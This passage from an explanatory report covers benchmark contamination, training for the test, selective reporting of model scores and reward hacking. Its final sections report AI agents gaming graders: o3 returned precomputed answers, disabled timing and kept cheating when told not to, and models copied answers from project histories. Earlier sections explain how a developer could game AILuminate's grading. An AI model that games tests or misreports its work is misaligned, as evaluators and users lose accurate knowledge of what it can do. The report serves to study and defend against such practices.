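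Spiesberger and colleagues call these figures lower bounds, because they searched only part of the data and the judge missed some duplicates. But wrongly accepted pairs could inflate the figures, because one match is enough to count a problem as duplicated. A judge that wrongly accepted 1% of pairs would find a false duplicate for 63% of problems after checking 100 pairs per problem. The researchers therefore had a stronger model recheck the accepted pairs. Such errors hardly affect the MBPP result, because about 40% of the closest matches were duplicates. They could affect the CodeForces figure more, because the single closest match was a duplicate for only 28.4% of problems.

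The MBPP result also reflects how basic the exercises are. Any large collection of programming text will include ways to flatten a list, and a developer that removed all such material would remove much of what a beginner needs to learn. In the CodeForces data, too, easier problems were more likely to have a duplicate.

Standard filters remove very few of these items because they work by matching text. Spiesberger and colleagues tested several developers' published methods on the duplicates they had found. The most effective removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates, and the one Anthropic described for Claude Opus 4.5 removed 0.78%. All the methods together removed 10.87% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.57% of the MBPP duplicates.

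A developer can instead search for training tasks that are similar in meaning to benchmark questions, though blinding rules out this kind of search too. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a search that compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 benchmark questions by matching text and assessing what each task required.

### Practising on half a test

Spiesberger and colleagues tested how training on lookalikes affects scores by splitting benchmarks in half at random. They trained Olmo 3 on exact copies or generated lookalikes of the questions in one half, using answers with reasoning written out by Claude Opus 4.5. They then tested it on the original questions in both halves. Memorisation alone would raise the score only on the practised half. They also used a separate control test, meant to measure a similar skill, to check whether any gain carried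 over.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two of the benchmarks. MuSR tests multi-step reasoning about stories such as murder mysteries, and its control was TrueDetective, a set of detective puzzles. MBPP's control was HumanEval, the other collection of short programming exercises. For MuSR, the table shows results on the most heavily altered of three kinds of lookalike.

| Benchmark | Extra training | Practised half | Other half | Control test |
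|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | None | 66.0 | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| MuSR | Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR | Lookalikes | 87.5 | 87.9 | 29.8 |
| MBPP | None | 46.4 | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| MBPP | Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| MBPP | Lookalikes | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

Training Olmo on 125 MuSR questions raised its score on the other 125 by up to 22 points. Training on texts that were similar in meaning to the questions, but not duplicates, changed the score by less than three points, so a shared topic does not explain the gain. Claude's written reasoning may explain some of it. Spiesberger and colleagues got larger gains when a better model wrote the reasoning, so Olmo may have learned a stronger model's approach to MuSR's stories as well as the structure of the questions.

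Results on a third benchmark, the logic puzzles of ZebraLogic, were less clear. Training on exact copies raised the score on the unpractised half by 6.5 points, but training on lookalikes barely helped, and one heavily altered kind of lookalike lowered the scores on both halves by more than eight points. Olmo's training data already contained exact copies of about half the test, so many of the "unseen" puzzles were not new to the model. The Olmo team has since corrected this error.

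The researchers then tested a smaller proportion of lookalikes. From the MBPP matches, they estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples are duplicates of any given test question. They put MuSR lookalikes into a set of 10,000 ordinary examples at that rate, four for each of 125 questions, and trained three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on it. After ten passes through the data, the models scored 9.9 to 11.4 points higher on the unpractised half than the same models trained without lookalikes. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the model trained without lookalikes got worse, falling from 57.4% to 51.0% between the fifth and tenth passes.

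Spiesberger and colleagues call this rate realistic, but it is realistic for MBPP, not for MuSR. They found no duplicates of MuSR in the Olmo data they searched, and adding four for every practised question made lookalikes 5% of the training set. The 10 to 11 points therefore don't show how inflated published MuSR scores are. They better indicate how much a developer could gain by preparing on purpose, since 500 generated items were enough.

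### Why rewording removed the gains in other experiments

Schaeffer and colleagues trained small models on copies of the MATH test. The models lost all their gains when the problems were reworded, because they could score only by reciting solutions. Olmo 3 has 7 billion parameters and could already answer two thirds of the MuSR questions. A model that capable can learn a method from worked examples and apply it to other questions.

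Variety in the training items probably also matters. A model that sees the same text many times can do well in training by memorizing it. If it sees several versions of a problem, memorizing one version helps less than learning a method that solves them all. The MBPP results fit this explanation, because exact copies helped mainly on the practised half and lookalikes helped almost equally on both. The realistic-dose experiment supports it only partially. For Olmo 3, exact copies added 0.2 points on the unpractised half and lookalikes added 11.4, but the difference was not statistically significant. For the two Qwen models, exact copies worked about as well as lookalikes.

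These findings suggest that comparing scores on old and new questions, such as those in GSM8K and GSM1k, will not reveal practice on lookalikes, because such practice also raises scores on new questions of the same kind. After training on MuSR lookalikes, Olmo's scores on the two halves each rose by more than 19 points and ended less than half a point apart. The close match between public and private scores in *GIM* is therefore good evidence against leaked questions but not against training for the test.

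### Whether the skill carries over

Spiesberger and colleagues use the term "shallow generalization" for gains that extend to unseen questions from the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. Their experiments support the claim about unseen questions better than the claim about related benchmarks. Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing gives about 24%. The puzzles were so hard for it that a real improvement in reasoning might not have raised its score. The control for ZebraLogic was a set of science questions, which have little to do with logic puzzles.

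Practising on MBPP lookalikes raised the model's score on HumanEval, the best-matched of the three controls, by 11.7 points, more than it raised the MBPP score. In this case the model seems to have become better at programming. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge that their controls are imperfect. They recommend that anyone who publishes a benchmark score also publish the model's score on a control test that measures the same skill and on which the model scores well above chance.

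Older studies found gains that did not transfer to other tests. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) cites work by Bi and colleagues, who added multiple-choice questions to a model's training data. The model's scores rose by more than 10 points on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU but stayed the same on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test without answer options. The paper also cites a 2023 analysis by Paster, who found that some models heavily optimised for GSM8K and MATH did poorly on other mathematics tests.

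### Learning the format of a test

A developer can prepare a model for a test even without lookalikes, by training it on the type of task the test uses. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025; first released in 2024) calls this "training on the test task", a term that covers any use of knowledge about a test's tasks during training. For example, the developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their mixtures of training data partly by checking which gave better benchmark scores. The study showed that such preparation can distort comparisons between models even when no questions have leaked.

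The researchers tested 56 open models on MMLU and GSM8K and compared those trained before November 2023 with those trained later. They chose that date because from about then developers' reports began to mention practices of this kind. Newer models often also use more computing power, so the researchers separated the two effects with the formula

*A* = α · max(0, log *C* − *c*) + θ*N* + *r*

where *A* is accuracy, *C* is the computing power used in training and *r* is the accuracy of random guessing. The constant *c* marks the point at which scores begin to rise above guessing. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of a newer model over an older one trained with the same computing power. It was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

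Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then gave every model the same extra training before the test. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the newer models' advantage shrank to half a point on each test. In another experiment, they gave this training only to some copies of the older models. Those copies outscored the untrained ones by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' original advantage.

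Leaked questions were probably not the main cause, because the newer models' lead depended on the format of the test. On ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, two other question sets, a model's answer is usually taken to be the option it rates as the most probable continuation of the question. Newer models had no advantage in that format. When the researchers listed the options and asked the models to pick one, as MMLU does, newer models led by 12 and 11 points. When they tested the models on MMLU without listing the options, the newer models' lead almost disappeared. The newer models were better at answering multiple-choice questions but showed no clear advantage in knowledge.

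### When practice is legitimate

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not regard this preparation as misconduct. They compare it to training at high altitude, which gave runners an advantage at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. The organisers did not ban altitude training afterwards, and other athletes took it up. The researchers would likewise let developers prepare as they wish, and have evaluators give every model the same task-specific training before comparing them.

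Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks. The extra training raised the average agreement between rankings from different benchmarks, measured by Kendall's τ, from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, the chance that two benchmarks put a given pair of models in the same order rose from 76% to 88%. The method shows how good each model could become after further training, which is useful to a company that plans to adapt one. It would be of little use for a safety test, because training every model to refuse dangerous requests would hide which developers had already done so.

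Models also acquire useful skills through practice. Someone who wants help with school arithmetic benefits from a newer model's 19-point advantage on GSM8K, even if an older model could have caught up with more training. Spiesberger and colleagues raise a similar point as a "fundamental objection" to their own project. If developers include every common task in the training data, it may matter little that a model generalises poorly to unfamiliar ones. They accept the objection but say people should then openly acknowledge that the test resembles the training data. They also doubt that such a model would be as useful as one that can handle unfamiliar tasks.

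Testing a model on a different test of the same skill is the best way to tell useful practice from mere test preparation. Song and colleagues similarly distinguish "exam-oriented competence" from understanding that transfers to new tasks. Bi and colleagues' multiple-choice practice added more than 10 points on MMLU and none on TriviaQA, so the higher MMLU score was misleading as a measure of knowledge. The MBPP lookalikes added 7.2 points on unseen MBPP questions and 11.7 on HumanEval, so the higher MBPP score reflected a real improvement. The developer's intention doesn't affect this comparison, because a team that only wanted a higher score may still have taught its model to program.

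### How a developer could prepare for AILuminate

MLCommons drew the practice prompts and hidden prompts for its AILuminate benchmark at random from the same pool (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025, *AILuminate*). It uses the hidden prompts for official grades. Each set has 1,000 prompts for every hazard category. Anyone can download a tenth of the practice set, and MLCommons supplies the rest on request. Some prompts imitate a naive user who asks outright for something dangerous. Others imitate a user who knows a little about AI safety and offers a misleading excuse, such as being a safety researcher.

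MLCommons asks developers not to train on the practice prompts, because the practice score would then be useless for predicting the official one. But it also offers a practice test for "iterative in-house alignment" to the benchmark, and another that uses the same private grading models as the official test. Developers can see how the grader classified individual practice prompts, adjust their model and try again, so they can fit it to the benchmark without training on any of the prompts.

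The rules do forbid some forms of preparation. Ghosh and colleagues give the example of a developer that studies the hazard categories' topics and tunes its model to selectively refuse questions about them. MLCommons can permanently ban a system for breaking the rules, but its checks include periodic declarations by developers. The list of safeguards for version 1.0 marks canary strings, which could reveal training on the practice prompts, as not adopted. Training on lookalike prompts that a developer wrote itself would be even harder to detect. It would also be harder to say exactly when such training broke the rule, since ordinary safety training also teaches models to refuse dangerous requests.

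The specialised advice category shows how a score could rise without any gain in safety. It makes up a twelfth of the test and covers medical, legal, financial and electoral questions. Graders accept advice if the response contains a suitable disclaimer anywhere, and they do not assess its accuracy. A model that had learned to add a one-sentence disclaimer to all such answers could pass nearly all of this category without changing its advice. The pilot's prompts did not cover this category, but a developer could look for similar shortcuts in the published rules for the others.

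### Practice scores and hidden scores

MLCommons balanced the practice and official sets so that a model should score about the same on both. A model that did much better on the practice prompts would probably have trained on them. Developers can compare the two grades, and MLCommons offers to investigate significant differences. Outsiders usually cannot make the comparison, because MLCommons does not let developers publish practice results under its name.

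The grades would also hide many differences between practice and official results. Most grades compare a model's share of unsafe responses with that of a reference system, and "Good" covers everything from half to one and a half times the reference system's share. If the reference system responded unsafely to 4% of prompts, a model could respond unsafely to 2.5% of the practice prompts (300 responses) and 5.5% of the official ones (660 responses) and be graded "Good" on both.

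Even identical scores on the two sets would not rule out training for the test. The sets come from the same pool, like the two halves of MuSR in Spiesberger and colleagues' experiment, so practice on similar prompts could raise both scores equally. MLCommons also let its suppliers write some prompts as variants of others, as long as they were not essentially the same. It then divided the pool at random, so variants of the same prompt could have ended up in both sets.

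### What a good score on the reserve set would show

A good score on prompts that no model had processed before, like those in the pilot, would be strong evidence that the model had not simply memorised safe answers. It would also show that the model responds safely to new prompts of the kind AILuminate uses. This matters because real users also ask for dangerous things outright or offer simple excuses. Even if the developer had trained the model on thousands of similar prompts, it might still respond more safely to those users.

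The score would be much weaker evidence about other kinds of request. AILuminate uses single prompts, so it does not test whether a user could get a dangerous answer over a long conversation. It also leaves out expert attackers who adapt their prompts to a particular model. Ghosh and colleagues describe a preliminary study in which the company PRISM Eval used software to rewrite prompts according to the model's responses. The prompts' effectiveness rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds. A model can therefore answer a fixed set of prompts safely and still give dangerous answers to someone who keeps rewriting them. AILuminate also does not measure helpfulness, so a model that refused almost everything could get a good grade, although MLCommons considers such models rare.

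A double-blind evaluation does little to prevent training for the test. It stops a developer from using the evaluator's prompts to write similar ones, but developers can already get 12,000 practice prompts for AILuminate. The secrecy would help a government institute more if it had published neither its categories nor any examples. Even then, the developer would learn the format of the questions from the mock version and the evaluation code.

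A second test of a different design would be more informative, and the pilot included one from Singapore's AI Safety Institute. If a model did well on AILuminate and badly on the Singaporean prompts, its developer might have trained it for AILuminate, but the model might also have struggled with local slang, or the second test might have been harder. Running several models on both tests would help separate these explanations. If one model ranked near the top on AILuminate and near the bottom on the Singaporean test, difficulty alone could not explain the gap, and an evaluator would have good reason to ask how the developer had prepared the model.

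## Testing many versions and reporting the best

A developer can raise its published score by testing many versions of a model and reporting only the best result, even if it has not prepared any of them for the test. Trask and colleagues open the pilot's technical report with the 27 variants that Meta tested on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. Chatbot Arena has no fixed set of questions to keep secret.

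### Twenty-seven versions on Chatbot Arena

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model *i* a strength π<sub>i</sub> and sets the probability that it beats model *j* at

π<sub>i</sub> / (π<sub>i</sub> + π<sub>j</sub>).

On the site's scale, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the votes, and a lead of 10 points about 51%.

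*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed records of about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, a developer that competes on the site. From January to March 2025, they also collected random contests and asked the anonymous models who had made them. The replies attributed 27 models to Meta and ten to Google. Meta had another 16 on a separate ranking for models that interpret images. Models sometimes name the wrong developer, so these counts are approximate. According to the paper's conference abstract, the developer with 27 variants then made one model public, and it ranked second.

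LMSYS (2024), the research group that started the site, published rules for private testing a year before Singh and colleagues called it an undisclosed policy, so their description is only partly fair. The rules let a provider test an unreleased model under an anonymous label until its rating settled or the provider withdrew it, and the provider received the result privately. But the rules apparently did not say explicitly that a provider could test many versions at once, since Arena, which now runs the site, promised to state this only when it replied to the study.

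The two sides also disagree about who could use the option. Arena says any provider could submit as many variants as it had capacity for, and that it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories and suspect that only some providers knew about the option. Even an equal rule would have favoured the large companies, because small laboratories have fewer versions to test.

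### How much luck adds to the best score

Suppose a test has 500 questions and a model's true accuracy is 70%. The standard error of its score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 2 percentage points. A developer that tests one version and publishes the result will report a score that is too high about as often as one that is too low. If it tests *k* equally good versions with independent errors and publishes the best, the score will on average be too high by

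*c*<sub>k</sub> × standard error,

where *c*<sub>k</sub> is the expected value of the largest of *k* random draws from a standard normal distribution. This is 0.56 for two versions, 1.54 for ten, 2.00 for 27 and 2.51 for 100. The best of 27 versions therefore scores about 4 points too high on average. Testing 100 versions would add only one more point.

The effect is smaller when all the versions answer the same questions. If those questions happen to be easier than usual, every version scores higher, so picking the best one takes advantage only of errors that differ between versions. If the versions' errors have a correlation of ρ, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.75, the best of 27 would be about 2 points too high instead of 4. The reduction is small on Chatbot Arena, because different voters judge each version on different prompts.

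Versions also differ in real quality, so the winner's lead usually comes from both quality and luck. Suppose their true accuracies have a standard deviation of 2 points, the same as the error in their scores. The top scorer of 27 would then score almost 6 points above the average version. About half of that lead would be luck and would disappear on a new test.

### What the choice was worth on the Arena

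This distinction accounts for much of the dispute over the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated variants whose true strength varied around a rating of 1,200. Their paper puts the benefit at about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena correctly objects that the result depends on how much variation the researchers assumed. The simulation shows that choosing the best of many variants raises a rating, but it doesn't show how much this raised Meta's rating.

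Arena itself estimates that reporting the best of 50 variants with 3,000 votes raises the rating by about 11 points. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. After 3,000 votes, the standard error of a model's win rate is about 0.9 percentage points, or 6 rating points, so the best of 50 equally strong models would rate about 14 points too high. An 11-point lead corresponds to winning less than 52% of head-to-head votes, so few users would notice it.

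Reporting only the best of several submissions can still change a ranking. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small Cohere model, without disclosing this to the site. One received a rating of 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. In a second trial, they submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both candidates for release. These received ratings of 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

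Arena replied, correctly, that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. The objection still holds, because a provider that can withdraw the lower of two scores benefits from that noise, while a competitor with a single entry has to accept whatever rating it gets.

Arena also argues that a benchmark should help providers find their best model. This is a fair defence of the part of the gain that reflects real quality, provided that voters' preferences are a good guide to quality and the provider releases the winning model.

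### The data that came with private tests

Developers also get users' prompts from private tests. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Arena disputes the study's figure of 8.8% for open models' share and says the correct figure is 40.9%. They differ mostly because the 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. Adding open-weight models brings the study's total to 38.6%.

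A company that enters more variants also receives more of the prompts that visitors write. Cohere's share of the prompts rose from 5.9% with one variant on the site to 19.4% with three. Old prompts are useful because visitors repeat some of them word for word, as they did in January with 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024.

To measure how much such data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on mixtures containing 0, 30 and 70% Arena data. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, and used another model as the judge. The win rate against a Llama model rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9% as the share of Arena data increased. Scores on MMLU, a set of exam questions, fell slightly, from 66.5% with no Arena data to 65.9% with the most. The experiment shows that private testing can give a developer material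 for practising on similar questions. Arena points out that ArenaHard has fixed prompts and no human voters, so the results don't show how much a model's public rating would rise.

### The Llama 4 that was ranked and the one that was released

When Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it reported a rating of 1,417 on the Arena for "an experimental chat version", which was not the version people could download. The Arena's operators said Meta "should have made it clearer" that the ranked model was customised for human preference. They added the downloadable version to the ranking and said they would update their rules. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes both Meta's announcement and the operators' statement.

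Within weeks of the launch, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in remarks quoted by Willison that it had been "relatively easy" for his team to tune a version of Maverick that could rank near the top. He said the released version had no such tuning and ranked lower.

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, later went further, telling the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit", as The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports. According to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*, he also said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun was leaving to found his own company and had other complaints about Meta, but Zuckerberg's remarks support him on the Arena.

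Using different models for different benchmarks produces a set of scores that no single model achieved. Suppose one version scores 80% on mathematics and 60% on programming, while another does the reverse. A table that takes the better score for each subject shows 80% for both. Each score may be accurate, but customers can't get a model that scores 80% on both subjects.

Arena has since tightened some of its rules. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, lets a provider have a model ranked shortly before its general release if the provider confirms in writing that the ranked and released versions are identical. Arena removes the model if they differ. Once tests of a publicly available model have begun, nobody can stop them, and Arena publishes the score. But providers may still test several unreleased variants, receive the results privately and withdraw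 the variants they don't like.

Arena now marks the score of a model tested before release as preliminary until it has collected enough new votes. This reduces the bias from selection but may not remove it. If Arena combined 3,000 votes from before the release with 2,000 new ones, three fifths of the original bias would remain. Counting only the new votes would remove the bias, but the margin of error would be wider at first.

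### How returned scores reveal a hidden test

Choosing the best of many versions is a fairly weak way to exploit repeated testing. A developer gains more if it uses each score to design the next version.

A developer that knows nothing about a subject could submit 100 programs to a hidden test of 500 yes-or-no questions, with each program answering by its own arbitrary rule. Roughly half will score a little above 50% and half a little below. The developer then writes a final program that reverses the answers of those that scored below 50% and takes a majority vote among all 100. This program will score about 64% on the hidden test but only 50% on new questions. If the developer had instead published the best of the 100 original programs, its score on the hidden test would have been only about 56%.

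The developer in this example needs only the scores and never reads a question or an answer key, so encryption would not stop this kind of cheating. Each score reveals a little about the answers, and the final program combines that information.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, propose a way to give entrants in a competition useful feedback while releasing very few hints. The organiser chooses a step size η, such as one percentage point. When a new entry arrives, the organiser compares its score with the entrant's best published score:

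- If the new score is higher by more than η, the organiser publishes it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
- Otherwise, the organiser repeats the previous best score and reveals nothing else.

With a step of one point, the Ladder's published score can rise at most about 100 times, however many entries there are. Each entry can depend only on what the entrant has seen so far, so the number of different sequences of entries it could submit is also limited. Blum and Hardt use this to prove that, with *k* entries and *n* test questions, the error in the best published score grows no faster than (log *k* / *n*)<sup>1/3</sup>. With ordinary feedback, the error can grow as √*k*. Raising the number of entries from 100 to 10,000 can multiply the error by ten with ordinary feedback, but it raises the Ladder's bound by only about a quarter.

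This guarantee is weak for a small test. Ignoring constant factors, the formula gives an error of about 19 percentage points for 27 entries and 500 questions. The guarantee also assumes that each entrant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts an entrant holds. A developer that could enter every variant under a separate anonymous name would get around much of the protection.

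The reusable holdout is a related method for analysts who have their own training data. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a version called Thresholdout. The analyst submits a quantity to check, such as a model's accuracy, and a program calculates it on both the training data and the hidden data. If the two values are close, the analyst learns only that they agree. Otherwise, the program returns the value from the hidden data with random noise added. The number of checks the program can answer reliably grows exponentially with the size of the hidden set, as long as the number of disagreements grows no faster than the square of that size.

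An evaluator with matching public and hidden questions could use the same idea. If a developer's AILuminate practice score was within a point of its hidden score, MLCommons could tell the developer only that. Otherwise, it could give the hidden score with noise added. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) restricts the feedback further, to a yes or a no, which would be enough for a safety test that checks whether a model passes a threshold.

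In practice, repeated testing has often done less harm than the theory allows. Blum and Hardt applied their method to real entries from a Kaggle competition on photo quality. Its rankings did not differ significantly from those produced under Kaggle's ordinary rules, and they found little overfitting under those rules. Roelofs and colleagues found much the same in a larger comparison of Kaggle rankings. Most entrants try to build a better model rather than submit random answers to extract hints, and Kaggle limits how often they can submit.

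These results ease the worry that a hidden test gradually loses its value through ordinary use. They are less informative about selective reporting, because Kaggle ranks everyone on the same final data, whereas an AI developer can choose which of its results to publish.

### What the double-blind method changes

The enclave in the pilot would not have prevented Meta from testing 27 variants and reporting the best, so the case is a weak argument for the enclave, though it is a good reason to distrust published scores. Keeping the questions secret from a developer doesn't limit how many models it may submit or oblige anyone to publish a poor result. Trask and colleagues describe no limit on runs, no advance registration and no duty to publish, and Isaac and colleagues don't mention any of these in their announcement.

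The method does give an evaluator two useful controls. In Trask and colleagues' procedure, nothing runs until both sides approve it, so a developer cannot test 27 versions on the hidden questions unless the evaluator approves 27 runs. The parties also choose who receives the results. According to OpenMined, Google could not see the prompts or the responses in the pilot. A developer that never receives its scores cannot pick the best one or use them to improve the next version.

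Neither form of control determines what the public learns. Chatbot Arena's operators also knew how many variants each provider had submitted, and they allowed providers to submit several. In the pilot, AVERI gave Google a confidential report with some figures, and the partners published no scores. That was harmless because nobody used a score to promote the model. If the partners repeated the arrangement with ten models and Google announced only the best result, the public could not know about the other nine.

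A developer could also spread its tests across several evaluators and publish only the best result. Each evaluator would see only the tests it ran, and the one whose result the developer published might have followed every rule. This is a form of the selective reporting that Wohnig and colleagues describe, in which a developer draws attention to the subjects where its model does well.

Private testing is much less of a problem when it uses different questions from the final evaluation. Suppose Google tried 27 versions on AILuminate's public practice prompts and submitted only the best to AVERI. That version's practice score would be too high, but its score on the reserve set would not be inflated in the same way, because Google had not used those prompts to choose it. A single run on unseen questions, with a promise to publish the result, would be a good remedy for selective reporting. The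 pilot used unseen questions but did not include a promise to publish.

### Whether the tested model is the one on sale

Even an honest report of every run would mislead buyers if they received a different model from the one tested, as happened with Llama 4 Maverick. The double-blind method provides only part of the evidence needed to rule out such a switch.

The attestation identifies the software that the enclave loaded. In the pilot, Google streamed in the model's weights separately, and Trask and colleagues do not describe any published record that would identify the weights. The approved program could easily provide one by hashing the weights as they arrived and including the hash in the signed result. The hash would reveal nothing useful about the weights, but it would commit Google to the exact model that took the test.

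Trask and colleagues speculate that if a model tried to change its own weights during a test, the attestation would fail and the machine would stop. For that to happen, the system would have to include the weights in its checks and keep checking them while the model ran. Even then, the attestation would verify only what happened inside the enclave.

Customers use a model through an app or an API, on machines that give them no such evidence. A developer could test one set of weights and sell access to another under the same name. It could also keep the weights but change the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, or the filters that block some of its answers. These changes are often legitimate. Developers also compress weights to save money, which changes the fingerprint completely but may hardly affect the answers.

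Running the public service in enclaves as well would provide the strongest evidence, because customers could compare its fingerprint with the one from the test, but this would be a large undertaking for a developer with many millions of users. A simpler check would be to send the same non-secret prompts to both the enclave and the public API, then compare the answers. Small differences could come from the hardware or from randomness in the wording, but a model tuned to please voters would probably stand out over a few hundred prompts.

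The comparison would have to continue after the test because a developer can replace the model at any time. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, an older version of the site's rules, required an API to stay unchanged while its model was ranked. The policy does not explain how the site would detect a breach.

### Rules that would make the best score meaningful

Singh and colleagues propose that Chatbot Arena permanently publish the score of every variant it tests, including private ones. They would also cap the number of variants, for example at three per provider at a time. The cap would apply to the whole company, because outsiders cannot verify whether two models behind an API are different products.

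Limiting the number of versions would still leave much of the inflation. The best of three equally good versions would score about 1.7 points too high on the 500-question test, compared with 4.1 for the best of 27. Publishing every score works better, because readers can see how many attempts there were and correct for them. But developers may then stop submitting early versions to outsiders, and early tests are the most likely to find problems in time to fix them. It would make sense to allow private tests during development with different questions and keep the reserve set for the official result.

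Registering evaluations in advance would reveal when results go unreported. Before each run, the developer and evaluator would publish the benchmark's name, the weights' fingerprint, the scoring rule and a reporting deadline. If no report appeared, anyone could ask why. Medical researchers register clinical trials for the same reason. PeerBench, a system proposed by Wohnig and colleagues, would provide some of the necessary records because it would run models in a sealed environment and keep signed logs of their inputs and outputs. An enclave could produce a similar log of completed runs without exposing the questions.

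PySyft already allows the result to go to the evaluator first, which would prevent the developer from cancelling publication after seeing a bad score. But the evaluator also needs the right to publish over the developer's objections and permission from the benchmark's owner. MLCommons' current rules would not give AVERI that permission.

Developers have little reason to accept such terms while outside tests are voluntary, because a company that expects a poor score can decline to be tested. A buyer or regulator could change that by refusing to consider scores from unregistered tests.

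## Models that exploit the grader or the test environment

Registering every run would show how often a developer tested its models, but not how a model earned its points. Agents sometimes get full marks without doing the task, which researchers usually call reward hacking. This can happen even if no questions have leaked.

### Why training rewards shortcuts

Developers train agents largely by reinforcement learning, which makes behavior that scored well more likely. But the score is only a stand-in for what the developer wants. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of rewarding a model for passing a set of tests when the goal is working code. In an early case, a program that was supposed to finish a virtual boat race learned to drive in circles collecting bonus items because that scored well.

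A simplified calculation shows how quickly a rare shortcut can become common. Suppose a model tries the shortcut in 1% of its attempts and scores 90% with it, while its honest attempts score 30%. If each round of training makes each approach more common in proportion to its average score, the odds of taking the shortcut triple every round, and after five rounds the model would take it in 71% of attempts. On an easier task, where honest attempts also score 90%, the shortcut would stay at 1%. Real training is more complicated, but Rogero cites a benchmark by Thaman whose results fit the pattern. Some models that did not cheat on its standard tasks cheated on harder versions.

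Developers do not normally train a model on its benchmark scores, so the model gains nothing by cheating on a benchmark. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, explains the cheating as a habit learned in training. METR says its test tasks probably resemble the tasks on which developers train models to get high scores.

Misunderstanding the task does not explain all of this cheating. METR asked OpenAI's o3 model ten times whether one of its cheating plans matched the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. METR also added instructions to one task and ran each wording 20 times. According to the figures Rogero reproduces, o3 planned to cheat in 80% of runs with the original prompt, 80% when told not to cheat, and 95% when told to use only methods the task's designer probably intended. The increase from 80% to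 95% is only three runs, so the last instruction may not have made cheating more likely, but it didn't reduce it.

### Three routes to an unearned score

A common flaw in scoring programs is that they accept results from a machine the agent controls, so the agent can change the results instead of doing the task. In one of METR's examples, o3 had to write a fast program, but it found the correct answer the scoring system had already calculated and had its program return that. It also disabled part of the timing, so the program appeared to run almost instantly. A scoring rule can also be too loose. In one of CAISI's cybersecurity benchmarks, Hamin and Edelman found models that got credit for crashing a server with a flood of traffic when the task was to exploit a particular vulnerability.

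An agent may also be able to find the answers in the test environment, either in a file it can open or in the history of the software project it is working on. The developer of IQuest-Coder-V1 claimed a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, but the model had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the projects' histories. An agent with internet access can also find answers online, such as the published fix for a bug or a walkthrough of a hacking exercise. Evaluators have to address each of these sources separately, because an agent without internet access can still open an answer file on the test machine.

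Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley have measured how vulnerable eight popular agent benchmarks are. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that, without solving a single task, the team's program scored 100% on six of them, about 98% on GAIA, a test of general assistance, and 73% on OSWorld, a test of using a desktop computer.

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the source of the IQuest-Coder figures, describes BenchJack, an automated auditor also from Berkeley. BenchJack first maps the points where the scoring program handles data that an agent can influence. It then looks for eight known types of flaw, writes an exploit, and runs the benchmark to measure the exploit's score. It found 219 flaws across ten benchmarks, and its exploits got near-perfect scores on nine of the benchmarks. One exploit for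 SWE-bench Verified was nine lines long.

BenchJack's exploits could use only information and actions available to a model in an ordinary run. But BenchJack read each benchmark's code before writing the exploits, and a model taking the test may not be able to do that. The results therefore show how much a model could gain by cheating, but they don't measure how often models cheat.

BenchJack can also alternate between attacking a benchmark and repairing it. On four benchmarks without fundamental design flaws, this reduced the share of exploitable tasks from nearly 100% to less than 10%. Within three rounds, BenchJack could no longer exploit OSWorld or WebArena, which tests how well models use websites. A more capable attacker might still find flaws, but evaluators could remove many this way before testing any model.

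### How often models cheat

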